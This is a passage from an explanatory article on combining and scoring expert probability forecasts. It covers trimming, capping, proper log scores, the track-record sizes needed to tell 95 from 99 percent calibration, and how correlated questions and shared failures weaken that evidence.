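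Trimming avoids the choice by dropping the highest and lowest answers. The log-odds pool of the middle three experts, at 95, 97 and 99 percent, is 97.5 percent whether the fifth expert says 99.9 or 100. But trimming also removes the expert at 90 percent, who may be the only one to have noticed a problem with the survey. On a panel of five, it discards 40 percent of the answers. On a panel of 50, dropping five answers from each end discards 20 percent.

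Capping the answers keeps every expert in the pool. With a cap of 99 percent, the answers are 90, 95, 97, 99 and 99, and the pooled forecast is 97.2 percent, which leaves a 2.8 percent chance of failure. That chance is 5.8 percent with a cap of 95 percent and 1.8 percent with a cap of 99.9 percent. The training company would buy insurance under a cap of 95 or 99 percent and decline it under a cap of 99.9 percent. An organiser who picks the cap after reading the answers is in effect picking the forecast, so the rules should set the cap before the answers come in.

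### Caps and honest answers

Capping forecasts in the score changes what experts gain from honesty, whereas capping them in the pool leaves each expert's own score unchanged. Suppose the organiser scores every answer above 99 percent as if it were 99. An expert who believes 99.9 percent then has the same expected log score, 0.0146, from writing 99, 99.9 or 100. No other answer does better, so the score is still proper, but it is no longer strictly proper because the honest answer is one of many that do equally well. The organiser can't learn anything from the difference between answers of 99.2 and 100, since the experts had no reason to think about which to give.

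When the organiser replaces only answers of exactly 100 percent with 99, an expert who wrote 99.9 can score worse than one who wrote 100. If the share stays below 10 percent, the first has a log score of 6.91 and the second has 4.61, where lower is better. An expert who believes 99.9 still gets the best expected score by writing 99.9, but writing 100 is safer if one large miss would ruin their ranking for the year.

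It is better to put the limit on the form. If the form accepts nothing above 99.9 percent, an expert who believes 99.99 percent will enter 99.9, and all the experts know before answering that the worst possible log score is 6.91. The organiser then scores exactly what the experts entered and applies any lower cap only to the pool.

### How many forecasts tell 95 from 99 percent

Whether to trust the expert at 99 percent or the one at 95 depends on their track records, which need to be long. If a forecaster's near-certain forecasts each come true with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that n forecasts include no misses is pⁿ. A 95 percent chance of at least one miss therefore requires ln 0.05/ln p forecasts, rounded up.

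| How often the forecasts come true | Chance of 30 without a miss | Forecasts needed for a 95% chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 29 |
| 95% | 21% | 59 |
| 99% | 74% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 2,995 |

A record of 30 hits and no misses is only modest evidence that a forecaster is right 99 percent of the time rather than 95 percent. A forecaster who is right 95 percent of the time has about a one in five chance of producing that record, and one who is right 99 percent of the time is 3.4 times as likely to produce it. An organiser who thought the two rates equally likely beforehand should now give the 99 percent rate a probability of about 78 percent.

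A hit is 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, times as likely if the forecaster's true hit rate is 99 percent as it is if the rate is 95 percent, while a miss is five times as likely at 95 percent. One miss therefore cancels about 39 hits, so a record of one miss in 40 forecasts gives almost no evidence for either rate over the other.

With 181 forecasts, the organiser can reliably tell a forecaster who is right 99 percent of the time from one who is right 95 percent of the time. If the organiser accepts the forecaster's 99 percent when there are four misses or fewer, the first forecaster passes 96 percent of the time and the second passes 4.9 percent of the time. LEAP asks about 66 questions a year. If a panelist gave near-certain answers to a quarter of them and they all resolved quickly, collecting 181 would take 11 years. Murphy and colleagues plan to run the panel for three years.

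A better score wouldn't shorten the wait. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) consider forecasts that give a full probability distribution for a quantity, such as the share of assisted hours. They build on a proof that no proper scoring rule can separate the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tails, and show that combining several scores doesn't help. They recommend separately checking whether outcomes pass a high threshold as often, and by as much, as forecast. That check needs extreme outcomes, which are rare by definition.

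### Related questions count for less

All of these sample sizes assume independent questions. Suppose the 30 forecasts cover ten topics, with three thresholds for each, like the 10, 18 and 30 percent of work hours. If the three forecasts on a topic always come true or fail together, there are only ten separate tests. A forecaster who is right 95 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of no misses in ten, and one who is right 99 percent of the time has a 90 percent chance. A clean record is then only 1.5 times as likely for the second forecaster as for the first.

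Usually the link is looser. With m forecasts on each topic and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, n forecasts give about as much information on the failure rate as

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If there are three forecasts on each topic and ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 2, so 299 forecasts are worth about 150, and the organiser needs 598 to do the work of 299.

Adding experts doesn't add outcomes. If all five experts answer the same 60 questions, the organiser has 300 forecasts but only 60 outcomes. When one outcome surprises everybody, all five experts miss on that question.

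A rare shared cause of failure is the hardest to detect. Suppose that each year there is a 4 percent chance of something that makes every near-certain AI forecast fail, such as a war that stops the supply of chips. In other years, each forecast has an independent 1 percent chance of failing. A forecast then fails with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01, or 5 percent, so the right forecast is 95 percent. But if the organiser scores 30 forecasts in one year, the chance that none fails is 0.96 × 0.74, or 71 percent, close to the 74 percent chance if 99 percent were the right forecast. Scoring 300 forecasts that year wouldn't help, because the shared cause either acts that year or doesn't. The organiser would need 74 years of results to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.
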